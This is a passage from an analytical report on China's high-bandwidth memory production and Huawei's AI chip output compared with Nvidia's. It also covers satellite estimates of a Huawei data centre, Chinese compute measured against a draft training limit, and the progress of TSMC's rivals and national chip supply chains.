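CXMT produced early HBM samples in partnership with Tongfu, a Chinese packaging company, according to a Reuters article carried by GDN Online. DIGITIMES later reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* then reported that HBM3 had slipped to the second half of 2026. But at the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was already making HBM3E in small quantities.

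CXMT therefore seems to be about a year ahead of its plan for HBM3E, but calling the product HBM3E may overstate CXMT's progress. A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than that company's HBM3E. The HBM3 standard allows about 0.8 terabytes a second per stack, a third less than HBM3E.

Reuters reported on 28 October that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, although only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. The figures came from two unnamed people, and Popa and ServerNews both repeat them unchanged. According to a Morgan Stanley report of 5 December, cited in 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, mass production began in November with a yield of about 40%. Two days earlier, the bank Nomura had estimated a yield of about 25% after final testing. The banks may be measuring yield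 at different stages.

The difference in yield greatly affects volume. Suppose a wafer has room for 500 HBM dies. If 25% of them end up in working eight-die stacks, the wafer produces about 16 stacks. At 40% it produces 25, and at SK Hynix's 70% it produces about 44.

Some in the Chinese industry expect CXMT's yield to reach 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027. In support, the Chinese news site Kuai Keji cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10–20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024. That figure is doubtful for SK Hynix, whose head of yield told the Financial Times in May 2024 that the company was close to its 80% target, according to TrendForce's *SK Hynix Revealed Progress for HBM3e, Achieving Nearly 80% Yield* (2024).

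Only HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) divides CXMT's yield losses between making the dies and stacking them. Its wording is muddled, but it appears to give yields of 30% for the dies and 70% for the stacking, which multiply to 21%, close to the overall yield of 20% it gives. If the split is right, CXMT's stacking already succeeds about 96% of the time per layer (0.96 to the eighth power is about 0.7), and the dies are the main problem.

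Wccftech puts the yield of CXMT's DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, at around 80%. HBM dies are larger and need vias, so their yield should be lower, but a drop to 30% would be surprising. It would be useful to know how much of the loss comes from the dies and how much from stacking, because CXMT can work on its dies with equipment it already has, while better stacking may require machines it cannot freely buy.

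**Equipment.** SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that export controls covered the advanced bonding machines made by Hanmi, a South Korean company. It thought CXMT could run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost, buy tools for making vias from Japan, and use years' worth of equipment stockpiled in 2024. ServerNews is more pessimistic, citing restricted access to advanced tools as one reason CXMT cannot catch up. CXMT's low yields don't show which view is right, because any company new to HBM would have them.

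CXMT can also send wafers to outside packaging companies. Tongfu and JCET are both building capacity for vias and stacking, steps that the three leading HBM makers do themselves. An inspector counting Chinese HBM might therefore have to visit several companies.

### Customers and planned volumes

Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip company Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*. Huawei has received samples of CXMT's older HBM3. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. These shares may be too high if Huawei's rivals are further along with HBM3E.

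These customers have little choice. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese companies raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September because memory had become expensive. Foreign HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

CXMT's three main factories process about 100,000 wafers a month each. The South Korean newspaper MK, cited by Wccftech, reported a plan to use 20% of the company's output, or about 60,000 wafers, for HBM3. SemiAnalysis expects a slower start, in estimates that Epoch AI uses for its own forecast:

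| End of year | CXMT wafers a month for HBM |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Making HBM takes wafers that CXMT could use for ordinary DRAM, which is currently extremely profitable. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) puts the company's gross margin at 85%. If yields are 80% for ordinary DRAM and 25% for HBM, CXMT has to charge more than three times as much per gigabyte for HBM to earn the same from a wafer, even before the cost of stacking. Hüber, in *20-30 % Yield*, thinks scarcity in China might allow such prices. If it doesn't, the government may still want the HBM. CXMT has money from the state chip fund, and DIGITIMES describes it as under heavy political pressure to succeed.

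### Other Chinese makers

XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, is also starting to produce HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, is preparing to make DRAM and has explored an HBM partnership with CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*. YMTC would contribute its experience with hybrid bonding, which joins the copper in neighbouring dies directly. Without solder bumps between the dies, more of them fit in a stack of the same height. Epoch AI expects two other DRAM makers, JHICC and Swaysure, to have significant HBM capacity by 2030.

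### Stockpiles and ordinary memory

Until now, Chinese AI chips have mostly relied on foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, after the United States announced its restrictions but before they took effect. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in all of 2026.

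After the deadline, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday still supplied China with packages that held HBM next to chips that did not work, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Much of what remained was HBM2E, which is two generations older than HBM3E. Huawei can use it only in older designs such as the 910C, not in its new Ascend 950DT. Smuggling could replace some of the stockpile, but at great expense. Epoch AI calculates that buying ten times Huawei's expected domestic supply for 2028 would cost over $40 billion, even at a low price of $15 a gigabyte.

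Huawei's other substitute is LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Huawei has not said what memory the Ascend 950PR uses, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably LPDDR or something similar. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the computing dies to be HBM. The 950PR and the 910C both have 128 gigabytes of memory, but the 950PR can read it only half as fast.

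The lost bandwidth matters less when a model processes a user's prompt, a stage called prefill, than when it writes its answer. In prefill, the chip can handle thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so slow memory is a small handicap. When the model writes its answer, the chip has to read the weights again for every token. The 950PR's peak speed is about 1,000 trillion operations a second in FP8, so it has to perform about 625 operations on each byte it reads to stay fully busy. The 950DT, which has HBM, needs only 250.

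Slower memory now looks usable for part of the work of running leading language models, although SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that it was unsuitable for them. Huawei has designed a chip with slower memory specifically for prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, and planned to make it in large numbers. But a system that uses this chip still needs some chips with HBM to generate the answers, and Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no other AI chip with slow memory.

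### A few years or longer?

In 2025 SemiAnalysis said China would have no domestic AI chip industry without foreign HBM. But it also thought CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its wafers once it had converted its production lines. It considered that conversion inevitable, although well-designed sanctions could slow it greatly. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly CXMT can add equipment and improve its yields.

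Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease considerably by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Its smuggling calculation implies that Huawei would receive roughly 270 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM in 2028, enough for about 11 million 24-gigabyte stacks, which is nearly as many as in China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects that by then Huawei's main constraint will have started to shift from memory supply to the performance of each chip.

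Huawei appears to be planning on similar progress. It says its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will read 14.4 terabytes a second from memory, 3.6 times as much as the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects Chinese memory to be between HBM3E and HBM4 by then.

For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 wafers a month, twice CXMT's present capacity and 18 times China's HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Other estimates put China's total at 1.4 million wafers, of which the same share would be 420,000 for HBM.

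Those who expect a longer delay point to the leaders' progress. DIGITIMES put CXMT three to four years behind SK Hynix, while Kuai Keji estimates two years and thinks the rest will be easy because Chinese companies are good at expanding production. But high-bandwidth memory is also getting harder to make. The industry's roadmap includes 20-layer stacks. If a company succeeds with 95% of layers, only 36% of its 20-layer stacks would work, compared with 66% of its eight-layer stacks.

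China will probably have large amounts of HBM3-class memory by about 2028, since CXMT has the wafers, customers who will pay almost any price, and a yield that should improve with practice. Matching SK Hynix's latest product could easily take into the 2030s because, as with logic dies, the leader keeps improving. Even the 2028 date may be optimistic, because the dies also have to be stacked, and CXMT's packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed. DIGITIMES reported that it would open by the end of 2025, but the opening later moved to mid-2026 and then to the end of that year.

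## How much AI computing power China could produce alone

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, so Huawei's output is the best guide to the country's. It also estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider because each Nvidia chip is far more powerful. Huawei's chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

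### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

Memory is the component Huawei is shortest of, so Epoch AI calculated how many chips each source of memory could support and added up the results. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed, which is about 0.51 of an H100's for the Ascend 950 and 0.76 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
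| Ascend 950PR | Probably LPDDR from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 867,000 |

This total is within 2% of Epoch AI's own figure, but some of the rows are uncertain. The 750,000 comes from a news report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated smuggling by treating the unusually high revenue of two Samsung memory distributors as sales of restricted HBM and assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

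The row for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned production rate only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut the 2026 figure by three quarters. That figure may still be too high, because CXMT began mass production of HBM3E only in November.

The overall total is better supported. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. For 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 and Epoch AI 800,000, though the two figures are not fully independent because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

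Huawei admitted in September that its chip supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It has also put off selling its AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Without foreign dies or memory

McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's 910Cs depend on foreign memory and that many also use logic dies from TSMC, which made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Without the 910Cs and the 950DTs that use smuggled memory, Huawei would have 990,000 chips in 2026, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2% of Nvidia's output.

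Epoch AI's figure for domestic production is lower because it counts only chips with Chinese HBM and leaves out the 950PR. On that basis, Huawei makes about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million, so Epoch AI concludes that Huawei could stay around 1% of Nvidia through 2028. Chinese production would still increase eightfold.

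The true share could be somewhat higher than 1% if Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory, because Epoch AI's domestic figure leaves out chips without HBM. Huawei now plans to launch a 960PR in the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That chip may also avoid HBM, as the 950PR probably does.

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table, which need 2.14 million dies of about 400 mm². A wafer has room for about 145 of these dies, after allowing for space lost at the edge. If a quarter of them work, Huawei needs about 5,000 wafers a month, which is a quarter of even the low estimate of China's advanced capacity. Most of the rest can go to phone processors and other companies' chips.

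This is what China could make if it lost access to foreign dies and memory but could still run its existing fabs. None of it is independent in the sense used here, because SMIC prints the dies with ASML's scanners and Japanese photoresist.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This is a rough estimate for a chip with no published specifications. Even that output would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

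### From too little memory to weak chips

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors: how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Combined gap | About 200× | About 100× |

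In 2026, Huawei's smaller supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for most of the gap with Nvidia. By 2028, the difference in computing power per gigabyte of memory contributes nearly equally. Even with as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei would then produce only about a ninth as much computing power. Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows because its later chips do much more arithmetic without a matching increase in memory.

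The 9× figure is uncertain because it depends on how much memory the Rubin Ultra will have, which Epoch AI expects to be Nvidia's main chip in 2028. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes per chip, but early reports said 1,000 and more recent ones mention 192. The choice of measure matters too. Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028 if it is measured by the total speed at which the chips can read memory.

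Huawei could also use more logic per gigabyte of memory, though Epoch AI thinks SMIC's wafer supply might then become the limit. SMIC may have room to make more Ascend dies. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave them a small share of its capacity mainly because phone processors made better business sense, and that this could change quickly.

### Larger packages and clusters

Huawei can't expect large gains from smaller transistors. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by about 20%, and TSMC's processes will probably remain about twice as dense through 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei is aiming for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of Ascend chips. Sources other than density would have to provide a factor of nearly 6.

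Part of it will come from larger packages with more or bigger dies, which will lower yield somewhat. Nvidia's packages are growing as well. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the largest possible die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

Another part comes from redesigning the chip for shorter number formats, which improves some specifications much more than others. 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, gives the speed of a system with 4,096 Ascend 960s as 8 × 10^18 operations a second in FP8. That makes each chip about as fast as an H100 and twice as fast as an Ascend 950. Shilov's headline gives 120 × 10^18 for a system of 15,488 chips, almost four times as much per chip, presumably in FP4. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from FP8 speed, which would leave out much of that improvement. It updated its forecast after Huawei's announcement and still expected about 1% in 2028 (*Geopolitics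 of AI*).

Huawei also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910Cs, which together have the computing power of about 290 H100s. An Nvidia rack links 72 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 180 H100s. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 chips.

In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build a network that does this for 8,192 chips, so it puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and joins eight groups through another layer of switches. Data travelling between distant chips shares links and may be delayed. The system works well only if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

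For the Ascend 960, Huawei is moving the parts that turn electrical signals into light closer to the processors. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* that Huawei designed the system for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. Better networks can reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, but they do not increase the number of chips. McGuire calculates that even with very high production, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

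### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other, copper to copper. Some signals then travel a short distance vertically instead of a long distance across the die, which saves time and power.

Huawei is starting with phone processors. It says its 2026 Kirin chip fits 54% more transistors above each square millimetre of the package than the previous one. It also advertises 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that the chip can't achieve both at once. The first folded Ascend AI chip is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack logic dies in 2028, with transistors much smaller than SMIC can make.

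Phones are a far easier place to start stacking dies than AI chips are. A phone processor gives off around 10 watts of heat, while an AI chip gives off hundreds, which are harder to remove from a stack. Yield is an even bigger problem. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it can't discard the bad dies first, so a stack works only if both of its dies happen to be good. With the 70% yield in Epoch AI's phone example, about half of the stacks would work (0.7²). At the same defect density, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 12% of stacks made from them would. For 800 mm² dies, about 1% of stacks would work.

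China has some advantages here. The memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way, and US export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

LogicFolding would help Huawei's individual chips compete with Nvidia's, but it would do much less to increase the total computing power China can produce. A folded chip uses silicon from two wafers, so SMIC still has to print every transistor. Unless the shorter wires make the chip much faster, the same number of wafers would provide about the same computing power as without folding, minus the chips ruined during bonding.

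### Other estimates and other designers

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar estimate in December 2025. In the central case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s. That comes to about 630,000 H100-equivalents, which McGuire puts at under 3% of Nvidia's output, falling to 1% in 2027. A deliberately generous case with twice as many chips gives 4% or 5% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 falls between the two cases. McGuire was arguing for keeping export controls, so the numbers deserve scrutiny, but the generous case already assumes more chips than Epoch AI does.

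The market-research firm Futurum is much more optimistic. Its *Escape Velocity* predicts that Chinese AI processors will be free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028, and notes that Huawei's revenue from them grew almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, gives $7.5 billion for the whole of 2025. If both were right, Huawei would have earned 63% of the year's revenue in one quarter, so the two figures probably measure different things. In any case, revenue is poor evidence of freedom from foreign suppliers, because much of the 2025 revenue came from the 910C, which contains foreign parts.

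Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design AI chips. Export controls have pushed Chinese designers towards more specialised chips that are cheaper to make on the processes available in China, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. These chips could get more computing out of each wafer for some tasks. But the companies need the same Chinese HBM as Huawei, so adding designers mostly increases competition for it. Epoch AI's projections leave these companies 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei used its share, China would make about 1.4 million H100-equivalents with domestic HBM that year, including Huawei's 1 million.

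### Shares of revenue, chips and computing power

The Financial Times expects Huawei to take the largest share of China's AI chip market in 2026. Huawei can lead that market despite its tiny share of computing power worldwide, partly because Nvidia can sell so little in China and partly because market share measures spending rather than computing power.

Suppose a company could freely buy both Huawei and Nvidia chips, and spent $1 billion on each brand. At Epoch AI's rough prices of $20,000 for a Huawei Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, it would get 50,000 Huawei chips and 25,000 Nvidia chips. A B300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, and a 950DT has about half that of one H100. Huawei would therefore have 50% of the revenue and 67% of the chips, but only 29% of the computing power.

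China's share of the world's AI computing power in use is also larger than its share of production. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including imported chips.

### Horinger

Satellite images offer a partial check on these estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study a large Huawei AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They identified the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat those could remove, and from that worked out how much power the servers could use. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour suggested which buildings were running.

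Three buildings at the Horinger site were operating by August 2026, with about 170 megawatts for servers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings hold 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). They think only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power.

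Horinger would hold about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei sold, according to Epoch AI's sales figures, which is plausible for one of China's biggest sites. If it had room for more than the total sold, the study would have cast doubt on those figures. This is a fairly weak test, because the researchers used the same figures to decide which chips were in the buildings, and only the power estimate is independent of them.

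### A small share of a very large total

Horinger is small beside Colossus 2, but the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. An agreement that limits training runs must account for how much computing power a country has, whatever its share of the world total.

Huawei's output for 2026 shows how large that amount is. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format. If 880,000 of them ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform

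880,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations

That is about a thousand times as much as DeepSeek used to train V3, and 3,000 times the MIRI draft's limit, which the chips would pass in 47 minutes.

No single project could use all of these chips today, because they leave the factory over a whole year and go to many customers, most of whom want to run models as well as train them. Horinger alone would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. But larger sites may be coming. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek plans a big order of Huawei chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. At Horinger's power use per chip, a gigawatt would run about 660,000 chips.

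Many of the chips are also a poor fit for training. The 950PR makes up half of the units and 44% of the computing power, but Huawei designed it for reading prompts, and its slow memory would limit its performance in most training. Without the 950PR, the total falls to about 1.7 × 10^27.

The 40% is probably too high as well. On paper, a 910C has 76% of an H100's performance, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performs only 60% as well. Huawei's software is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

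Training on Chinese chips is possible, though. Zhipu AI has documented doing it with Ascends, and Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no other notable developer that had done so. At least 40% of leading models come with no information about their hardware, so there may be others. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

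Even with these large reductions, China could far exceed the limit in the MIRI draft. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM alone, running at 20% of their peak speed instead of 40%, would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 200 times that limit.

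## Whether other firms and countries could build their own supply

China is the only country seriously trying to replace every foreign step in chipmaking at once. Other companies and governments have narrower aims. Samsung and Intel want some of TSMC's business, and Japan wants a company of its own that can make the most advanced chips. All of them buy their EUV scanners from ASML.

### TSMC's rivals

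| Company | Most advanced process | Reported yield | Wafers a month | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2 nm, in production since 2025 | About 55% in April 2026 | 50,000 planned in Texas | Tesla, Preferred Networks |
| Intel | 18A (2 nm-class), in production since 2025 | 70% in November 2026 | About 40,000 in Arizona at full capacity | One, unnamed |
| Rapidus | 2 nm prototype | None published | 6,000 at first, then 25,000 | None in volume |

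Yield is Samsung's main problem. The 55% in the table is an outside estimate from *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* in Tom's Hardware, and TrendForce reports that a foundry typically needs a yield of 70% or more to keep costs low and supply stable.

Samsung partly makes up for this by charging about $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer, roughly a third less than TSMC. The discount helps customers with small dies more. If Samsung's 55% yield is for a 140 mm² phone die, and TSMC gets 70% on the same die at $30,000 a wafer, the simple yield formula gives 18% at Samsung and 36% at TSMC for a 400 mm² AI die. Dividing price by yield, a wafer's worth of working phone dies would cost about $36,000 at Samsung and $43,000 at TSMC, while a wafer's worth of working AI dies would cost about $110,000 at Samsung and $83,000 at TSMC.

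Even so, Samsung is attracting customers because TSMC cannot meet demand. Samsung expects orders for its 8 nm and finer processes to exceed capacity in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*. Its largest known 2 nm contract is a $16.5 billion deal to make Tesla's AI6 chip, but Electrek (2026) reports that yield problems have delayed mass production to the end of 2027 at the earliest. Amazon and Google are also considering Samsung, according to Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. Orders from either would matter more for AI than Tesla's, because TSMC now makes both companies' AI chips.

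*Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, may begin trial runs that month and should start commercial production in 2027. Samsung can afford to wait for yields to improve. Its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) in a single quarter, nearly all of it from memory, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). By comparison, the whole Taylor campus costs about $44 billion.

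Intel has less money and fewer customers. Its Arizona fab can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, but Intel was leaving part of it idle until yields improved (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, 2026). In July its two 18A sites were reportedly making up to 15,000 wafers a month (Shilov, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, 2026). In November the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A and a yield of 70%, but did not say which measure of yield he was using (Rojas, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, 2026). Microsoft also agreed to use Intel's EMIB packaging, an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS, for chips it designs itself.

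Intel's next process, 14A, is due to enter high-volume production in 2029. The company has warned investors that it may pause or abandon 14A if no major outside customer commits to it. The number of companies at the leading edge could therefore fall from three to two, even though governments are paying to increase it.

**Rapidus** is the newcomer, and its largest shareholder, the Japanese government, can veto major decisions. The company licensed its 2 nm process from IBM and sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn it. It made a working prototype transistor in 2025 and aims to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, about two years after TSMC and Samsung. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports talks with more than 60 companies but no volume orders.

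Samsung, Intel and Rapidus will have trouble gaining on TSMC, which plans to expand its 2 nm-class capacity by about 70% a year (Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*). At that rate, capacity grows almost fivefold in three years. Samsung and Intel will probably make a noticeable share of the world's AI processors by 2028, mostly by taking orders that TSMC lacks the capacity to fill, but Rapidus is unlikely to.

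### TSMC's plants abroad

TSMC itself is building fabs outside Taiwan. Its first Arizona fab has made 4 nm chips since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. A second will start 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In Japan, TSMC's second Kumamoto fab will make 3 nm chips from 2028, Focus Taiwan reports. Its German plant is for car and industrial chips made with older processes.

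Taiwan will remain the centre, with TSMC building 13 fabs and packaging plants there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects Arizona to have about 30% of the company's 2 nm and finer capacity when the site is complete (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*). Building a fab abroad also does not move the whole supply chain. In 2025 the first Arizona chips went to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to TrendForce, though TSMC now plans to build packaging plants in Arizona.

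TSMC's new plants in Arizona and Kumamoto spread its production to more countries, but TSMC still controls the process. Samsung's Texas fab adds a location for a company that already makes advanced chips in South Korea. Intel gives the United States a domestically owned advanced foundry, and Rapidus would do the same for Japan. None of these plants reduces dependence on ASML. Intel's 14A may increase it, because Intel designed the process around ASML's high-NA scanners.

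Elon Musk's planned Terafab shows how hard it is to start making advanced chips without an existing chipmaker's help. Musk has said Terafab will use Intel's 14A process. TSMC is also discussing a partnership, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to run any shared plant.

### What a national supply needs

A state that wanted to make AI chips without depending on anyone else would need all of the following:

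- scanners, with immersion DUV as the minimum
- tools for etching, deposition, polishing and measurement
- wafers, photoresist, masks and very pure gases
- HBM, or slower memory and a chip designed around it
- advanced packaging and testing
- chip designers and design software
- engineers who have run a similar process
- money
- enough orders to keep the plant busy

Equipping a chip production line is a large task in itself. Rapidus has to install and calibrate more than 200 tools for its first line, according to Tom's Hardware.

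One leading-edge fab costs roughly $15–30 billion. Intel budgeted $28 billion for its first two fabs in Ohio. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona. Wei said this would probably pay for four or more plants, which works out to up to $25 billion each.

Building and equipping a fab takes about four years if the company already has a process and customers. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and hopes to begin production about four years later. Once the tools are installed, qualifying the production lines can take up to a year (EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*). Developing a new process as well brings the total to five to seven years, even for the market leader, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Without customers, a project can take much longer. Intel began building in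 Ohio in 2022, planned to open the fab in 2025, and now expects it to start operating in 2030 or 2031.

Orders matter so much because most of the cost is fixed. Rapidus needs about 5 trillion yen (roughly $32 billion) to reach stable 2 nm production, of which the government has promised 2.9 trillion. Spread over five years of output at 25,000 wafers a month, the total would be about $21,000 per wafer, excluding staff, chemicals and electricity. That is more than Samsung charges for a finished 2 nm wafer. If the fab ran at half capacity, the figure would be about $42,000. A government can cover the loss, but it has to keep paying until the fab gets enough orders.

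### Which countries come closest

| | Scanners | Other tools and materials | HBM production | Most advanced logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | None for advanced chips | Some | Yes | 2 nm |
| United States | Key parts only | Most tools, some materials | Little so far | 2 nm-class |
| Japan | Immersion DUV | Many tools, most materials | Only in Micron's plant | 12 nm (2 nm in development) |
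| European Union | Immersion DUV and EUV | Some | None | Intel 3, in Ireland |
| India | None | Very little | None | 28 nm planned |
| Russia | 350 nm | Very little | None | About 90 nm |
| Gulf states | None | None | None | None |

South Korea has the most complete production. Samsung can make the logic dies, the HBM and the package by itself, and SK Hynix leads the world in HBM. But the country is much weaker in equipment and materials. During a political dispute in 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept running but had to look for other suppliers quickly.

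The United States has Intel, the new TSMC and Samsung plants, the leading chip designers, and the companies that make most of the world's etching and deposition tools. Micron is also American, but it has made most of its advanced memory in Asia. The main thing the country lacks is a maker of lithography scanners. The US government has strong leverage over ASML, though, because ASML's EUV light sources come from its Cymer subsidiary in California. The United States and ASML could therefore each stop the other's production.

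Japan may be the best placed to make 7 nm-class chips without ASML. Nikon still sells immersion scanners, which Intel used for years to make its advanced chips. Tokyo Electron makes many of the other machines, and Japanese companies dominate photoresist. Japan would still have to replace American tools at some steps and find its own source of HBM, since Micron, an American company, owns the only plant in Japan. The Japanese government has shown no interest in doing this. It is instead funding 2 nm chips that require ASML's scanners, which makes sense if Japan expects to stay on good terms with the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

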